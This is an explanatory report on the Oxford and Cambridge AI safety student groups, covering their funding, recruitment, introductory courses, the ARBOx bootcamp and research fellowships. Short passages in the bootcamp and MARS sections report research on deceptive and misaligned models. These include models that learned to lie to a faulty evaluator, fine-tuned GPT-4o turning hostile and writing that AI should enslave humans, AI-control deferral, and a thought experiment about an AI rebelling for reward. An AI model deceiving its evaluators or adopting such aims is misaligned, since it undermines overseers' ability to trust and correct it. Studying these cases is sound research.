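OAISI's only published grants come from Open Philanthropy. Good Ventures lists two, totalling £23,575, both for access to a shared office in Oxford. The first was for £14,500, according to an earlier Open Philanthropy entry, which leaves £9,075 for the second. Open Philanthropy updated the total in September 2025. Its grant to CAISH was seven times as large as that total.

OAISI has other costs beyond those covered by these grants, and there is no public statement of who pays them. They include the programme manager's salary and ARBOx, which is free to participants and provides lunch for everyone and accommodation for people from outside Oxford. The size of the salary is also uncertain. One job site showed £30,000 to £40,000 for the post, while another copy of OAISI's *Operations manager* advert showed €60,000 to €80,000. Both may have been the sites' own estimates.

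Kairos is one possible source of support. The website for its Pathfinder programme quotes "James, University of Oxford", probably Lester, praising an earlier Kairos scheme that mentored organisers. In its job advert, OAISI also promised the new employee support from experienced organisers around the world, which sounds like the same kind of help. Pathfinder now offers money for group activities and stipends for graduate students who organise them, but there is no public record of it giving OAISI a grant.

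## How do the groups recruit technical and policy students?

OAISI and CAISH first meet students at free social events, then admit some to an introductory course of about six weeks, and then encourage the keenest to become members, join a committee or work on a research project. The courses admit technical students and policy students (those interested in AI governance, whatever their degree) on much the same terms, but technical students have more options afterwards.

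### First contact

In *Get Involved!*, OAISI first recommends that newcomers join its weekly mailing list. The emails cover events, reading groups and research programmes, so a student who is too busy in October can still hear about a course in January. OAISI also invites people to come to an event or meet a member of the group for a coffee, a walk or a quick call. In 2025–26 it directed most requests to meet to its programme manager. According to OAISI's committee page, James Lester, then president, was especially happy to talk to people from policy or less technical backgrounds. Such a conversation probably matters more to a law student than to a programmer, who can guess from the title whether a talk on neural networks will make sense.

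The events are mostly informal. Around April 2026, OAISI's calendar included pub socials at the Plough Inn, pizza picnics in Christ Church Meadow and drop-in sessions for people applying to summer programmes. CAISH holds a weekly social, and Meridian's *Cambridge AI Safety Hub* event listing says new faces are always welcome. In autumn 2025, Meridian also ran at least seven sessions of a course on language models and AI agents in the university's engineering department, where technical students would easily come across it.

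In one Lent term, CAISH opened its office on Wednesday afternoons to anyone who wanted to work on an AI project or find collaborators. People could do research, draft a policy report or read papers together. CAISH offered to introduce them to mentors, said it might pay for computing power, and promised prizes of up to £2,000 in total for the best projects. People had to say they were coming, but CAISH did not select participants.

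It is unclear how many people either group signs up at freshers' fairs, where societies run stalls for new students in October. A former head of Oxford's group recalled in *Mistakes I made running an AI safety student group* that the first term was so busy that students often missed events in the first two weeks, so the group needed more than one introductory talk.

The organiser had planned to attract people with talks and socials, then let those who were interested choose a reading group or research project. In hindsight, the organiser thought the talks took more effort than they were worth and that two or three would have been enough. The most engaged participants were just as excited about socials with no talk beforehand, but they are also the people who least need a talk to persuade them to come back. The founders of the 2022 group had also valued the socials highly. Neither account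 includes the views of students who came once and never returned.

### Oxford's introductory fellowship

OAISI's introductory fellowship in early 2025 took two hours a week for six weeks, starting in the second week of an eight-week term. This gave students a week to settle in and left the last week free. Participants met with a facilitator in groups of five to eight. Everyone can speak in a group of that size, and the discussion can continue if a couple of people are absent.

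Participants did all the reading during the session and had no homework. A student with two essays due could still come, and everyone had read the article before discussing it. But the course covers less this way, because a group that spends 45 minutes of a session reading has 75 minutes left to talk. The whole fellowship took 12 hours, compared with roughly 28 for a seven-week course on the original AGI Safety Fundamentals timetable.

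Everyone in OAISI's programme spent the first three weeks studying the same broad questions about the risks of advanced AI. They then split into technical and governance groups to study the most promising ways of reducing those risks. This let newcomers learn something about both kinds of work before choosing between them, though OAISI said it would take people's backgrounds into account as well as their interests. NAISI, the Nottingham group, has separate technical and governance fellowships.

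OAISI selected participants again before the second half. People who were unsure about AI safety had to commit to only six hours at first, and the specialist groups could be confident that their members wanted to be there. But hesitant students might lose their places just as they became interested. There is no public account of how OAISI made this second selection or how many people continued.

Facilitators received an hourly wage to arrange meeting times, answer questions on Slack between sessions, and bring printed readings and snacks. Volunteers might skip some of these tasks in a busy week. Facilitators could sign up for only half the course, so someone who knew a lot about governance did not have to teach the technical track.

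The fellowship's predecessor, which OAISI's *Strategy Fellowship* (2024) describes, also took two hours a week for six weeks but had no separate tracks. The planned subjects included:

- the scaling hypothesis, the idea that AI improves mainly because developers use more data and computing power
- how AI systems might take over, and how hard alignment is
- the supply chain for AI chips, and the differences between the United States and China
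- whether anyone could slow AI development down

OAISI wanted the Strategy Fellowship to suit both people already working on AI safety and students who knew only a little about it. Such a mixed group is difficult to teach because a researcher may want to argue about competing forecasts while a beginner is still working out what the forecasts measure. The 2025 fellowship covered strategic questions in its first half and more specialised material afterwards.

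No announcement of an autumn 2026 edition appears to be public, so it is uncertain whether OAISI still runs the fellowship in this form.

### Cambridge's Fast Track and membership

CAISH's main introductory course, the *AI Safety & Strategy Fast Track*, takes more time. The organisers told applicants for the February and March 2025 round to expect three to five hours a week for six weeks, or 18 to 30 hours in total, including reading, assignments and social events.

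After one to three introductory workshops, participants who passed the assignments could choose from specialist workshops and lectures, and had to attend at least four to complete the course. Some workshops involved programming in Python and others were about policy. Topics included how to reverse engineer a neural network, and whether restrictions on the semiconductor industry would ease or worsen a race between the major powers. OAISI's fellows joined either a technical or a policy track, whereas a civil servant on the Fast Track could presumably try a technical workshop without giving up the policy ones.

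The two courses also filter people in different ways. CAISH said openly that it would judge assignments, so participants knew what they had to do to stay on. But the assignments take time, and a capable student could drop out because of a heavy week of coursework.

All the workshops took place in Cambridge, and CAISH expected almost all participants to live there or in London. It said it would consider paying the fares of Londoners who could not otherwise come, and it provided dinner or snacks.

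CAISH has also run a course solely on policy, the six-week AI Safety Policy Fellowship. It took place in an earlier Lent term, almost certainly in 2024. Participants met weekly in groups of five to eight and read about explosive economic growth caused by AI, ways to stop dangerous AI from spreading, and compute governance, which means regulating AI through the computing power it needs. CAISH said that past participants included law and economics students, master's students in AI ethics or technology policy, and some people with technical backgrounds. As at Oxford, the facilitators were paid. It is not clear whether the policy workshops on the Fast Track replaced this fellowship.

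The Fast Track probably still exists. CAISH's entry in the students' union directory listed it in August 2026, though the entry is undated. No dates or syllabus for an autumn 2026 round appear to be public.

CAISH is more selective than many student societies, which anyone can join. It expects applicants to show good knowledge of AI safety, for example by having completed its introductory fellowship, according to its undated *Membership Application* form. Members discuss papers with invited researchers, who have included David Krueger of the University of Cambridge and Alan Chan of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. They also get priority for office desks, an intensive winter weekend of talks and networking, and CAISH's research programmes and bootcamps.

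This gives students a good reason to finish the introductory course, but it also makes the first selection more important, because a student who doesn't get onto the course may find it harder to become a member and so may lose priority for the research programmes. They can still learn the material elsewhere, since the introductory fellowship is only one way to show knowledge. CAISH does not say how much difference priority makes.

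OAISI doesn't appear to have a similar membership stage. In 2025–26, students who wanted to do more could apply to join its General Committee and help run the group.

### What the groups ask of applicants

Neither introductory course requires a technical degree. OAISI's *Resources and FAQ* says that people without a technical background can take part. It adds that some familiarity with how developers train AI is very helpful, but that people can acquire this without formal study.

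The requirements for technical and policy students differ much more for research and intensive training. In its *MARS 3.0 Participant Application* (2025), CAISH asked technical applicants to the summer 2025 round of MARS, its mentored research programme, for a background in machine learning or coding. It warned all applicants that they might have to take a coding test, complete a written assignment or attend an interview. Mentors could add their own tests or interviews. Presumably only technical applicants would face the coding test, and CAISH would judge policy applicants mainly on their written work and interviews.

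In the following round, applicants who passed the first stage might have to complete a separate application for each mentor within a week, according to CAISH's *MARS 4.0 Participant Application* (2025). Each could take up to two hours, so someone interested in three mentors could spend six hours on these applications before the final interviews.

The programmes compare as follows:

| Programme | Technical applicants | Policy or generalist applicants |
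|---|---|---|
| OAISI fellowship, early 2025 | No stated requirement | No stated requirement |
| CAISH Fast Track, 2025 | Machine-learning experience helps | No background in AI needed |
| MARS, summer 2025 | Machine learning or coding | No particular subject named |
| ARBOx, summer 2026 | Basic linear algebra, Python and AI safety | Competence, judgement and thoughtfulness about AI risk (OAISI cancelled this stream) |
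| CASRA research posts, autumn 2025 | ARENA or comparable technical skill | No separate route |

Programmers need linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices, to understand how a neural network calculates. A student who lacks it can take a course and apply again. Policy applicants face fewer formal requirements but find it harder to know whether they are good enough or how to improve. Selectors may also disagree more often about who has good judgement than about whose code works.

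### The cancelled generalist bootcamp

In 2026 OAISI planned to add a generalist stream to ARBOx, its technical bootcamp, for people who wanted non-research careers in AI safety, which OAISI (2026) called "probably underrated". The stream was scheduled to run alongside the technical one from 28 June to 10 July, and people could apply to both.

The likely subjects were forecasting, strategy, communicating AI risk, setting up new projects and organisations, and evaluating projects, grants and people. Each day would have combined a talk or organiser-led session with an afternoon group activity, such as a tabletop exercise, a short burst of writing or a small hackathon. In a tabletop exercise, participants typically play governments or companies responding to an imagined crisis. Participants would also have planned a longer project of their own.

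Much of this would have been useful to a policy student, but OAISI did not list law or regulation among its main subjects. The course was broader than a governance bootcamp and would have suited someone who hoped to run a charity or make films about AI just as well.

OAISI warned from the start that it might not run the stream, depending on how many people applied and how suitable they were. It promised that anyone it accepted could defer to a later year. It later edited the announcement, without giving a reason, to say that it no longer planned to run the stream but might in future.

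### Do technical students get more?

The number of places for technical and policy students would be the best measure of recruitment, but the groups have published very few figures. The few paid posts in *Cambridge AI Safety Research Assistantships (CASRA)* were all for students with strong technical backgrounds, even though some of the work could be on AI governance. There is no public breakdown of how many people took the technical and governance tracks on OAISI's fellowship or CAISH's Fast Track.

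In mid-2025 OAISI listed eight current and past activities on its home page. The researchers' dinners, ARBOx and the reading group on AI control were clearly technical, and the weekly project evening met in the computer science department. The introductory talks, the Strategy Fellowship and the introductory fellowship were for a mixed audience.

The eighth, OAISI's *Narrating AI Futures* symposium in February 2025, was a day of discussion about communication and advocacy. OAISI advertised guests from journalism, film and animation, including Suzy Shepherd, who wrote and directed the film *Writing Doom*. None of the eight was solely about governance. The governance track of the introductory fellowship totalled six hours over three weeks, whereas ARBOx gives technical students two weeks of full-time teaching.

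Oxford students interested in policy could also apply to Oxford GAP, a scheme outside OAISI that put students into teams of two to five to work on short AI policy projects for five to ten hours a week. Its applications have closed, and it is unclear when it last ran.

CAISH has balanced technical and policy recruitment more evenly. It has run a policy fellowship, and the Fast Track and MARS accept policy applicants. But its early machine-learning bootcamps and the CASRA posts favoured technical students.

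The groups' organisers have more mixed backgrounds than their programmes might suggest. In summer 2025 the Cambridge AI Safety Hub (CAISH, 2025) advertised for a "Technical AI Safety Programme Manager", but the job included teaching non-technical students and professionals. The advert described a background in computing, AI or mathematics as helpful but not required. At Oxford, four of the six people on OAISI's 2024–25 committee page studied computer science, often combined with philosophy. The following year, two of the five did.

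Recruitment seems to favour technical students, but mainly after the introductory course. Part of the reason may be practical, since OAISI could base ARBOx on ARENA's existing syllabus and a coding test is a fairly quick way to compare applicants. More programmes do not necessarily make it easier for a technical student to get a place. OAISI says that many more people meet ARBOx's technical requirements than it can accept. Nobody outside the groups can tell whether technical or policy applicants have the better chance without knowing how many of each apply.

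### Who may be put off

Selective courses that demand a lot of time can narrow the range of people who join. CAISH's 2025 advertisement for the Fast Track began, "Transformative AI is coming. What will you do?" A student who already believes the first sentence is more likely to apply than one who wants to argue with it. Such courses may also put off students who want to learn about AI law without changing their career plans, or who work in the evenings. If these students stay away, the group will hear fewer objections to its arguments.

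In early 2025 the Cambridge AI Safety Hub's office, where the policy fellowship had met, was on the second floor and had no lift. The Hub warned job applicants that it would be difficult to accommodate people with mobility needs, though it invited them to discuss adjustments.

Neither group seems to have published a direct reply to the objection about selection. Both encourage people who are unsure of themselves to apply, and CAISH makes a point of including those with unusual backgrounds. This may help applicants who underestimate their abilities, but it doesn't change how the organisers choose among applicants. The better answer is that some activities are open to everyone, so a student who doesn't get onto the Fast Track can still go to the weekly social.

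The former Oxford organiser wanted the group to appeal to philosophers, social scientists, economists, engineers and theoretical computer scientists all at once. The group lacked the resources to do this, and the organiser concluded in *Mistakes I made running an AI safety student group* that it had done "a mediocre job serving many audiences". This is one person's recollection, and the organiser admitted that colleagues might disagree completely.

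But the same group was also too narrow. It had set out to build a community of clever technical students interested in research, and when it needed a new leader, most of them thought research was more interesting and prestigious than organising. Few wanted to put up posters, book rooms or keep attendance lists. The organiser had taken the job because it seemed that nobody else would.

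## What does Oxford's two-week technical bootcamp teach, and does it work?

ARBOx (Alignment Research Bootcamp Oxford) teaches people who can already program how language models work, mainly by having them build one and study its inner workings. Participants rate it very highly, and several have gone on to competitive research fellowships. But OAISI selects participants from a pool of strong applicants, and nobody has published a comparison showing how many would have succeeded anyway.

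### Origins, dates and places

The syllabus goes back to MLAB, the machine-learning bootcamp that Redwood Research ran in January and August 2022. In *Apply for the ML Upskilling Winter Camp in Cambridge, UK*, Barnard, Hardie and colleagues announced a beginners' camp in Cambridge for January 2023, based on MLAB's first two weeks. CAISH followed it that spring with the Cambridge ML for Alignment Bootcamp, or CaMLAB. *Apply to the Cambridge ML for Alignment Bootcamp (CaMLAB)*, by an organiser posting as hannah (2023), set out the plan day by day. Participants needed no machine-learning experience but had to do 12 to 24 hours of preparation. They would spend the first week on general skills, such as building an image-recognition network, before starting on language models in the second.

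ARENA, the longer London course, also descends from MLAB. McDougall and O'Rourke (2023), in *ARENA 2.0*, named MLAB and a deep-learning curriculum by the researcher Jacob Hilton as its main sources. When OAISI launched its own bootcamp with *Apply for ARBOx* (2024), it condensed ARENA's syllabus and credited CaMLAB as an inspiration. It has since scheduled four runs:

| Run | Dates | Whom OAISI wanted |
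|---|---|---|
| First | 6–17 January 2025 | People with a fairly strong technical background who had not studied how language models work inside |
| Second | 30 June–11 July 2025 | Mainly postgraduates and professionals, with some strong undergraduates |
| Third | Probably January 2026 | Unclear |
| Fourth | 28 June–10 July 2026 | Anyone with the basic skills, with graduate or professional experience a plus |

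The plan for the fourth run is public, but OAISI does not seem to have published an account of how it went. The generalist stream that OAISI had hoped to add did not go ahead.

Applicants do not have to be at Oxford. OAISI provides free lunches and accommodation, and may help with travel costs. For the first run, it particularly encouraged strong applicants who planned to work in governance, because it thought some knowledge of machine learning was useful in many AI safety jobs.

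Each run takes about 20 people. OAISI has not released the number of applicants, so the acceptance rate is unknown, but similar courses are hard to get into. The first Cambridge camp had 125 applicants for 20 places, enough for 16% of them. ARENA received 571 applications for its summer 2026 course and made offers to about 5% or 6% (its report gives the number of offers as both 30 and 35).

### Building a language model and looking inside it

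A former ARBOx teaching assistant recalled the second run's timetable in the discussion of *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The first day covered networks that process images. The second covered transformers, the type of network behind modern chatbots, and participants spent the next three days examining what goes on inside one. The second week had two days on reinforcement learning and three on a project. ARBOx moved much faster than CaMLAB, whose participants would not have built a language model until the second Monday.

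The model they build is GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. It has about 124 million adjustable numbers, or weights, which is tiny by current standards, so a participant can run it on modest hardware. It works roughly as follows:

1. The program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of 768 numbers.
2. The lists pass through 12 layers. In each layer, 12 "attention heads" copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. In "The cat sat down because it", for example, a head might carry information about the cat to the word "it".
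3. The layer then processes each token's list separately, before passing it on.
4. After the last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.

Participants write these parts themselves in Python. They can then check their version by loading OpenAI's published weights into it, since a mistake will probably make it produce nonsense instead of readable English. One participant in ARENA's summer 2026 course, which includes the same exercise, felt they had learned months of work in a few hours.

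Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to find out what a trained model uses its parts for, which is not clear just from knowing how they fit together. An early exercise covers a simple trick that language models learn. If "Ada Lovelace" appears in a text and "Ada" appears again later, the model predicts that "Lovelace" will follow. One attention head labels each word with the word before it, and a head in a later layer finds the word labelled "Ada" and copies it. Researchers call this an induction circuit.

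A harder example comes from a Redwood Research paper that OAISI has used for replication. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small predicts "Mary". Redwood's researchers traced this to 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, others make the model less likely to predict the repeated name, and others copy the remaining one. To test whether a head matters, a researcher runs the model on a sentence with different names, replaces the head's output in the original run with its output from this one, and checks whether the answer changes.

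Half of the second run covered interpretability and the other half reinforcement learning and replicating papers, according to an organiser's comment under OAISI's *Apply to ARBOx2* (2025).

### Training on human preferences, and a model that goes wrong

In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions and adjusts itself to earn more reward. Companies use a version of it, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to turn a model that merely continues text into a helpful assistant. People compare pairs of answers, and a separate network learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The training program then adjusts the language model to increase

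reward − β × (distance from the original model)

where the reward is the separate network's score, and β sets how heavily the program penalises the model for drifting from its starting point. If β is too small, the model may find strange answers that score well but that people would dislike. If it is too large, the model hardly changes. RLHF can also go wrong when the people giving feedback make mistakes, as in the project by Louis Thomson's team, whose models learned to lie to a faulty evaluator.

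For the fourth run, OAISI (2026) suggested replicating the work on emergent misalignment. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4o became broadly hostile after they trained it on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave harmful answers to about a fifth of a set of questions unrelated to code, and sometimes wrote that AI should enslave humans. This did not happen when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a security class, which suggests that the effect depended on the apparent intent behind the code.

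A participant could test this by training a small public model on the same examples and comparing its answers with the original model's. OAISI probably chose this paper because ARENA wrote new exercises on emergent misalignment, designed to take a day or two, in early 2026. OAISI also planned to teach steering vectors, which are patterns of numbers that a researcher adds to a model's internal activity to push its answers in a chosen direction, such as towards politeness.

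### A day on the course

According to OAISI's *Alignment Research Bootcamp Oxford* page, the bootcamp has lectures in the morning, short talks by experts at lunch and paired programming for the rest of the day, as well as some socials. In paired programming, two people work through an exercise together, typically with one typing while the other checks and makes suggestions. Teaching assistants help those who get stuck.

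The exercises are in ARENA's "notebooks", documents that mix explanation with unfinished code and automatic tests. Many notebooks contain more than anyone could finish in a day, and ARENA advises people to skip exercises or look at the solutions when they run short of time.

A software engineer with the username deco, who seems to have attended in summer 2025, described the bootcamp in *deco's quick takes*, using an AI model to edit the draft. Deco had prepared for a week but was often the weaker partner, struggling to remember basic commands while others had postgraduate or professional experience of machine learning. The partners were patient, and deco thought having someone demonstrate a concept was worth twice as much as struggling alone. Afterwards deco went back over the fundamentals more slowly, and decided while applying for a research programme that engineering would be a better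 fit. That decision may have saved deco several months, but it would not show up in a count of alumni in research fellowships.

### What participants reported

The main evidence about ARBOx comes from its own surveys. Participants' average agreement that the course had helped them develop technical skills was 9.15 out of 10, according to Lester, then OAISI's president, who had worked on admissions and evaluation for the second and third runs. Of 19 people who answered a question about the second run's length, 14 were happy with it and the other five wanted a longer course.

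If that run had 20 participants, as deco's account implies, almost everyone replied, so the results do not come only from enthusiasts. But people who had just spent two free weeks in Oxford with new friends may have rated the course generously. Lester acknowledged that end-of-course surveys can mislead, and said that a six-month follow-up was under way. OAISI does not appear to have published the follow-up results.

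The answers about length are also less informative than they seem. After ARENA's five-week course in summer 2026, 20 of the 26 participants thought the length was right and six thought it was too short. The split at ARBOx was almost the same, even though ARENA's course was two and a half times as long. Most people seem content with whatever length they signed up for, and a minority want more.

ARENA's surveys are better designed, because participants rate themselves before and after the programme. In summer 2026 their average rating rose from 3.0 to 6.0 out of 10 in reinforcement learning and from 3.7 to 7.3 in evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. ARENA also asked about particular tasks, and confidence in building a program that learns by PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, rose from 2.9 to 7.6. These are still self-assessments, but it is harder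 to overrate yourself on a specific task you have just done.

The same participants estimated that learning the week of reinforcement learning material on their own would have taken 3.3 weeks, compared with 1.3 weeks for the week on evaluations. If they were right, ARBOx loses little by omitting evaluations, but its two days on reinforcement learning, where teaching saves the most time, may be too few.

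### The argument on LessWrong

*A Proposal for a Better ARENA* is by someone who had taken and taught ARENA, taught at ARBOx, and become a research manager at MATS, a large mentored research programme. The writer valued ARENA but thought it taught the wrong things. Its exercises are small and have a correct answer, whereas a researcher has to decide which experiment to run, set up the computers and judge whether a surprising result is real. The proposal was to replace most of the teaching with four research projects, each a week long.

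The post also claimed that ARENA helps people's careers mainly as a signal, because selectors elsewhere trust its admissions process regardless of what it teaches. As evidence, it noted that many participants had done AI safety research before they arrived, and that at least four ARBOx alumni had won places on leading fellowships (two at LASR Labs, one at MATS and one at Anthropic). The post questioned what ARENA's extra three weeks added if two weeks were enough for these alumni.

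James Hindmarch, who leads ARENA, replied that ARBOx's alumni might equally have succeeded because a structured course makes people better applicants. The author then conceded that "signalling" might be the wrong word and suggested that the four would probably have won their places without ARBOx.

If ARBOx simply admits people who were going to succeed anyway, it changes nothing. That is a more damaging claim than saying the course works as a signal, because a signal helps people whom a selector might otherwise have overlooked. The author still recommended ARBOx over ARENA as a better use of time.

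Lester thought the signalling explanation was "at best incomplete". Participants agreed much more strongly that ARBOx had improved their skills than that it had sent a useful signal, and those with more research experience did not seem to find the course less useful. Lester also thought much of the value lay in confidence, motivation and a sense of direction, which people would struggle to get from studying the notebooks alone. These benefits probably don't grow in proportion to a course's length, which could explain why a two-week course does so well.

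Lester mostly agreed with the author about the notebooks. A minority of them provide most of the value, and many people get more than 40% of ARENA's benefit from ARBOx in 40% of the time. But someone with several free weeks would usually learn more from doing all of ARENA and then a few short research projects. ARBOx makes most sense for people with less time, including students with a fortnight between New Year and the start of term.

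A former ARENA participant who had since completed MATS agreed with Lester about confidence but was harsher about the teaching, saying that the exercises had done little to improve their research and that AI coding tools could now handle many of the details. That objection has become stronger as the tools have improved, and working with coding agents was among the additions most requested by ARENA's summer 2026 participants. The same person listed the validation of being accepted among the main benefits, which participants can get before the course begins.

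### Why good placements do not measure the course

OAISI says that ARBOx alumni have become MATS scholars, LASR participants, doctoral students, and researchers and engineers at organisations such as Anthropic and Redwood Research, but it does not say how many. Even a complete list would not answer the author's objection.

Suppose 200 people apply for 20 places, and OAISI chooses well. Eight of the 20 it admits would win a research fellowship within a year even without the bootcamp, and 18 of the 180 it rejects will win one too. If the course has no effect, 40% of its alumni still succeed, compared with 10% of the rejected applicants. If the course helps two more people succeed, the alumni's success rate rises to 50%. The gap between alumni and rejected applicants is then 40 percentage points, but the course is responsible for only ten of them.

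Six of the 26 participants in ARENA's summer 2026 course finished with confirmed full-time jobs in AI safety, but ARENA disclosed that all six had secured them before the course started. Two others were in hiring processes that had begun as a direct result of attending, which is better evidence that the course helped, although those processes may not lead to jobs.

A fair test would compare people who were equally likely to succeed beforehand. Because ARBOx has more qualified applicants than places, OAISI could set aside the clear acceptances and rejections, draw lots among those it cannot rank, and follow up everyone a year later. Hindmarch said ARENA had studied its borderline applicants, in unpublished work, and found that attending made a difference. He could not tell whether the difference came from what attendees had learned or from having ARENA on their CVs.

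ARBOx's small size makes a modest effect hard to detect. By the usual statistical standards, a study would need about 385 people in each group to reliably detect a rise from 40% to 50%. With 20 places a run and two runs a year, ARBOx would take almost ten years to reach that number. Detecting a rise from 40% to 70% would take only about 40 people in each group, or two runs, so OAISI could find out fairly quickly whether the course has a very large effect. To detect a modest one, it would have to pool its results with ARENA and similar courses.

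Fellowship places are also limited, so an ARBOx graduate who wins one may displace another good applicant. OAISI could measure skill directly by giving everyone in the lottery the same small research task a few months after the bootcamp and having it marked by people who do not know who attended.

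## What do the research programmes and summer fellowships offer?

A research programme gives someone a first project, an experienced mentor and a few months to produce something they can show an employer. CAISH covers the expenses of people on MARS, its part-time programme, but does not pay them. The full-time fellowships at ERA in Cambridge and GovAI in London pay about £1,000 a week. All three programmes are close to Oxford and Cambridge, but students there compete for places with applicants from around the world.

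### MARS from application to draft paper

The fifth run of MARS (Mentorship for Alignment Researchers) was scheduled for July to October 2026. Applicants sent in a general application by 3 May, and CAISH said it would move strong candidates to the second stage as it found them, so applying early probably gave some advantage.

Before the summer 2025 run, the Cambridge AI Safety Hub told prospective mentors that they would have the final say on which applicants they worked with, and that they were free to withdraw if they found nobody suitable. An applicant's chances therefore depend partly on which mentors they choose. Someone who applies only to a well-known researcher at Google DeepMind may be rejected while an equally good applicant to a less famous mentor gets in.

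The projects on offer in 2026 varied widely. Dollman's invitation to Florida students included one on AI control with James Lucassen of Redwood Research. It concerned "deferral", in which a weaker model that researchers trust takes over from a stronger one that they don't. Mathematicians could work with Pablo Villalobos on modelling how agents reason about each other, using category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics.

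There were also projects for people who don't program. In a notice to economics students at Columbia University, the Cambridge AI Safety Hub advertised a project to work out which AI commitments outsiders could monitor and enforce with today's tools, and another on whether Australia could turn its clean energy into data centres and diplomatic influence. A third, with the philosopher Elliott Thornley, was to measure how risk-averse AI models are. The idea is that an AI with bad aims might still cooperate if it preferred a safe, modest reward to a risky, large one.

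Suppose an AI can get $100 for certain by cooperating, or a 5% chance of $10,000 by rebelling. Rebelling pays $500 on average, so an AI that maximises its average winnings will rebel. But if it values money at the square root of the amount, cooperating is worth 10 and rebelling is worth only 0.05 × 100 = 5, so it will cooperate.

Successful applicants had two to four weeks of preparation, according to *MARS V* (2026), an events listing by Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker. They then met their mentors and teammates in person for a week, either 13–19 July or 20–26 July. CAISH considers this week the main difference between MARS and SPAR, a similar but fully remote programme, and says mentors and participants have mostly found that the week gives projects momentum.

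CAISH's notices give different locations for the week. The Cambridge AI Safety Hub (2026) told Oxford mathematics students that it would be in Oxford "despite 'Cambridge' in our name", while the Cambridge AI Safety Hub (2026) told students at Purdue University in Indiana that it would be in Cambridge. Oxford seems more likely, because the first notice draws attention to the change and the second may simply repeat the wording of earlier years. CAISH could also have used both cities, since there were two possible weeks. There is no public account of what happened.

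After the in-person week, the teams of two to four worked remotely for eight to ten weeks. CAISH told participants to expect 8 to 15 hours of work a week or more, which comes to between 64 and 150 hours in total. Each team had a research manager as well as its mentor, and at least $2,000 to spend on computing. The technical teams also had access to a paid version of Anthropic's Claude. If a powerful processor costs $2 to $4 an hour to rent, $2,000 buys 500 to 1,000 hours, which is plenty for experiments on small public models but far too little to train a large one.

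Teams aim to finish with a preprint, a conference paper or a post on LessWrong. CAISH planned to start a sixth run in December 2026.

### From British students to American departments

MARS used to be less ambitious and much more British. CAISH's *MARS 2.0* describes the run from January to April 2025, when the S in the name still stood for "Students". Participants worked "on a volunteer basis", and CAISH designed the programme mainly for people in Britain, especially around Cambridge, Oxford and London. It welcomed applicants from abroad if they could attend the week in Cambridge and meet regularly at times that suited Europe. CAISH offered participants £100 towards travel and mentors £400, so participants from abroad would have had to pay most of the fare themselves. Teams in the three cities could also meet for co-working sessions.

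The summer 2025 run was still "volunteer-based". It kept the old name, which referred only to students, although the Cambridge AI Safety Hub had opened both this run and the winter one to professionals as well.

By April 2026, the programme's name ended in "Researchers" and CAISH was offering to fly people to Britain. It advertised through Florida, Purdue, Columbia and the University of South Carolina. CAISH changed the list of projects to suit each department, describing work on markets and deterrence to economists and work on neurons to computer scientists.

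The programme became more generous as well as more international. In early 2025, participants received £100 for travel. CAISH now covers flights, visas, accommodation and meals during the in-person week, but it still does not pay participants for their research time. In summer 2025, it offered mentors $30 an hour. A mentor who spent ten hours with a team during the first week and an hour a week for the next ten would have earned about $600.

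### Two papers with a link to MARS

CAISH says that MARS participants have published at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, as well as at EMNLP, a conference on language technology, and ControlConf, a conference on AI control. It doesn't say how many papers they have published. The acknowledgements in individual papers are better evidence of what MARS contributed.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, the better documented of the two papers, appeared at NeurIPS in 2024. The researchers trained small networks, similar to language models, to output the largest number in a short list, then tried to prove how often the networks were right.

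The simplest proof is to run a network on every possible list. But if a list has four numbers and each can take 64 values, there are almost 17 million lists, and every extra number multiplies the total by 64. Someone who understands how the network works can write a much shorter proof. For example, if they know that it attends most to large numbers and copies them to the output, they can cover many lists at once.

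The researchers tried 102 proof strategies on 151 networks. Shorter proofs generally required more understanding of how the network worked, and more accurate understanding led to stronger guarantees. The main difficulty was the networks' many small errors, which had no obvious pattern. A short proof has to assume that these errors add up in the worst possible way, which weakens the guarantee. This would be a serious problem in proving something similar about a modern chatbot.

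The acknowledgements thank MARS for bringing some of the authors together and paying for computing and in-person research sprints. But they credit the Alignment Research Center, an American non-profit, with funding the project and "making it possible at all", and its founder, Paul Christiano, with providing the initial support.

The second paper is much more recent, and its link to MARS is weaker. In *A Self-Hosted, Time-Budgeted Agent for Lean Proof Refactoring*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe their entry in a competition at a NeurIPS 2026 workshop. Lean is a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Competitors had 48 hours and four processors to rewrite 60 existing proofs so that they were shorter, quicker to check and still valid in other versions of Lean.

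The entry used a free Chinese model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, without further training. For each proof, the model first explored several approaches and then spent the remaining time improving the best ones, while other software checked and scored every attempt. On average, the entry made the proofs 62% shorter and cut the computing effort needed to check them by 77%. All but two of the 60 proofs worked in every version of Lean the competition required. The team scored 79.25 out of 100 overall.

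All four authors were at the University of California, Riverside. They thank "MARS V" for credits, presumably to pay for computing. This is almost certainly the fifth run of CAISH's programme, since the name and dates match, but it is unclear whether the paper was a MARS project or the authors only used some of its money. The subject fits, as formal verification, the use of proofs to guarantee how software behaves, was among the areas where CAISH especially wanted mentors in 2025. However, the paper is about making proofs more efficient, and any benefit to AI safety is indirect.

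### ERA and its three tracks

ERA grew out of a student group, the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (CERI), which started at the university in April 2021 to encourage research on threats to humanity's survival. Students and full-time organisers ran CERI's summer research fellowship. In December 2022, ERA announced that a new non-profit would take over the fellowship and that CERI would go back to being a student group. The organisers changed the name partly because people kept confusing CERI with SERI, CHERI, BERI and LERI. They also wanted to be free to run a fellowship outside Cambridge.

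More than 60% of the 2022 fellows were undergraduates, and fellows could work on several kinds of catastrophe. ERA expected to have supported over 60 people by the end of summer 2023, in fields including AI, biosecurity, climate change and nuclear weapons. By summer 2025 the fellowship covered only AI. ERA planned to return to biosecurity in summer 2026 with a separate fellowship on risks involving both AI and biology.

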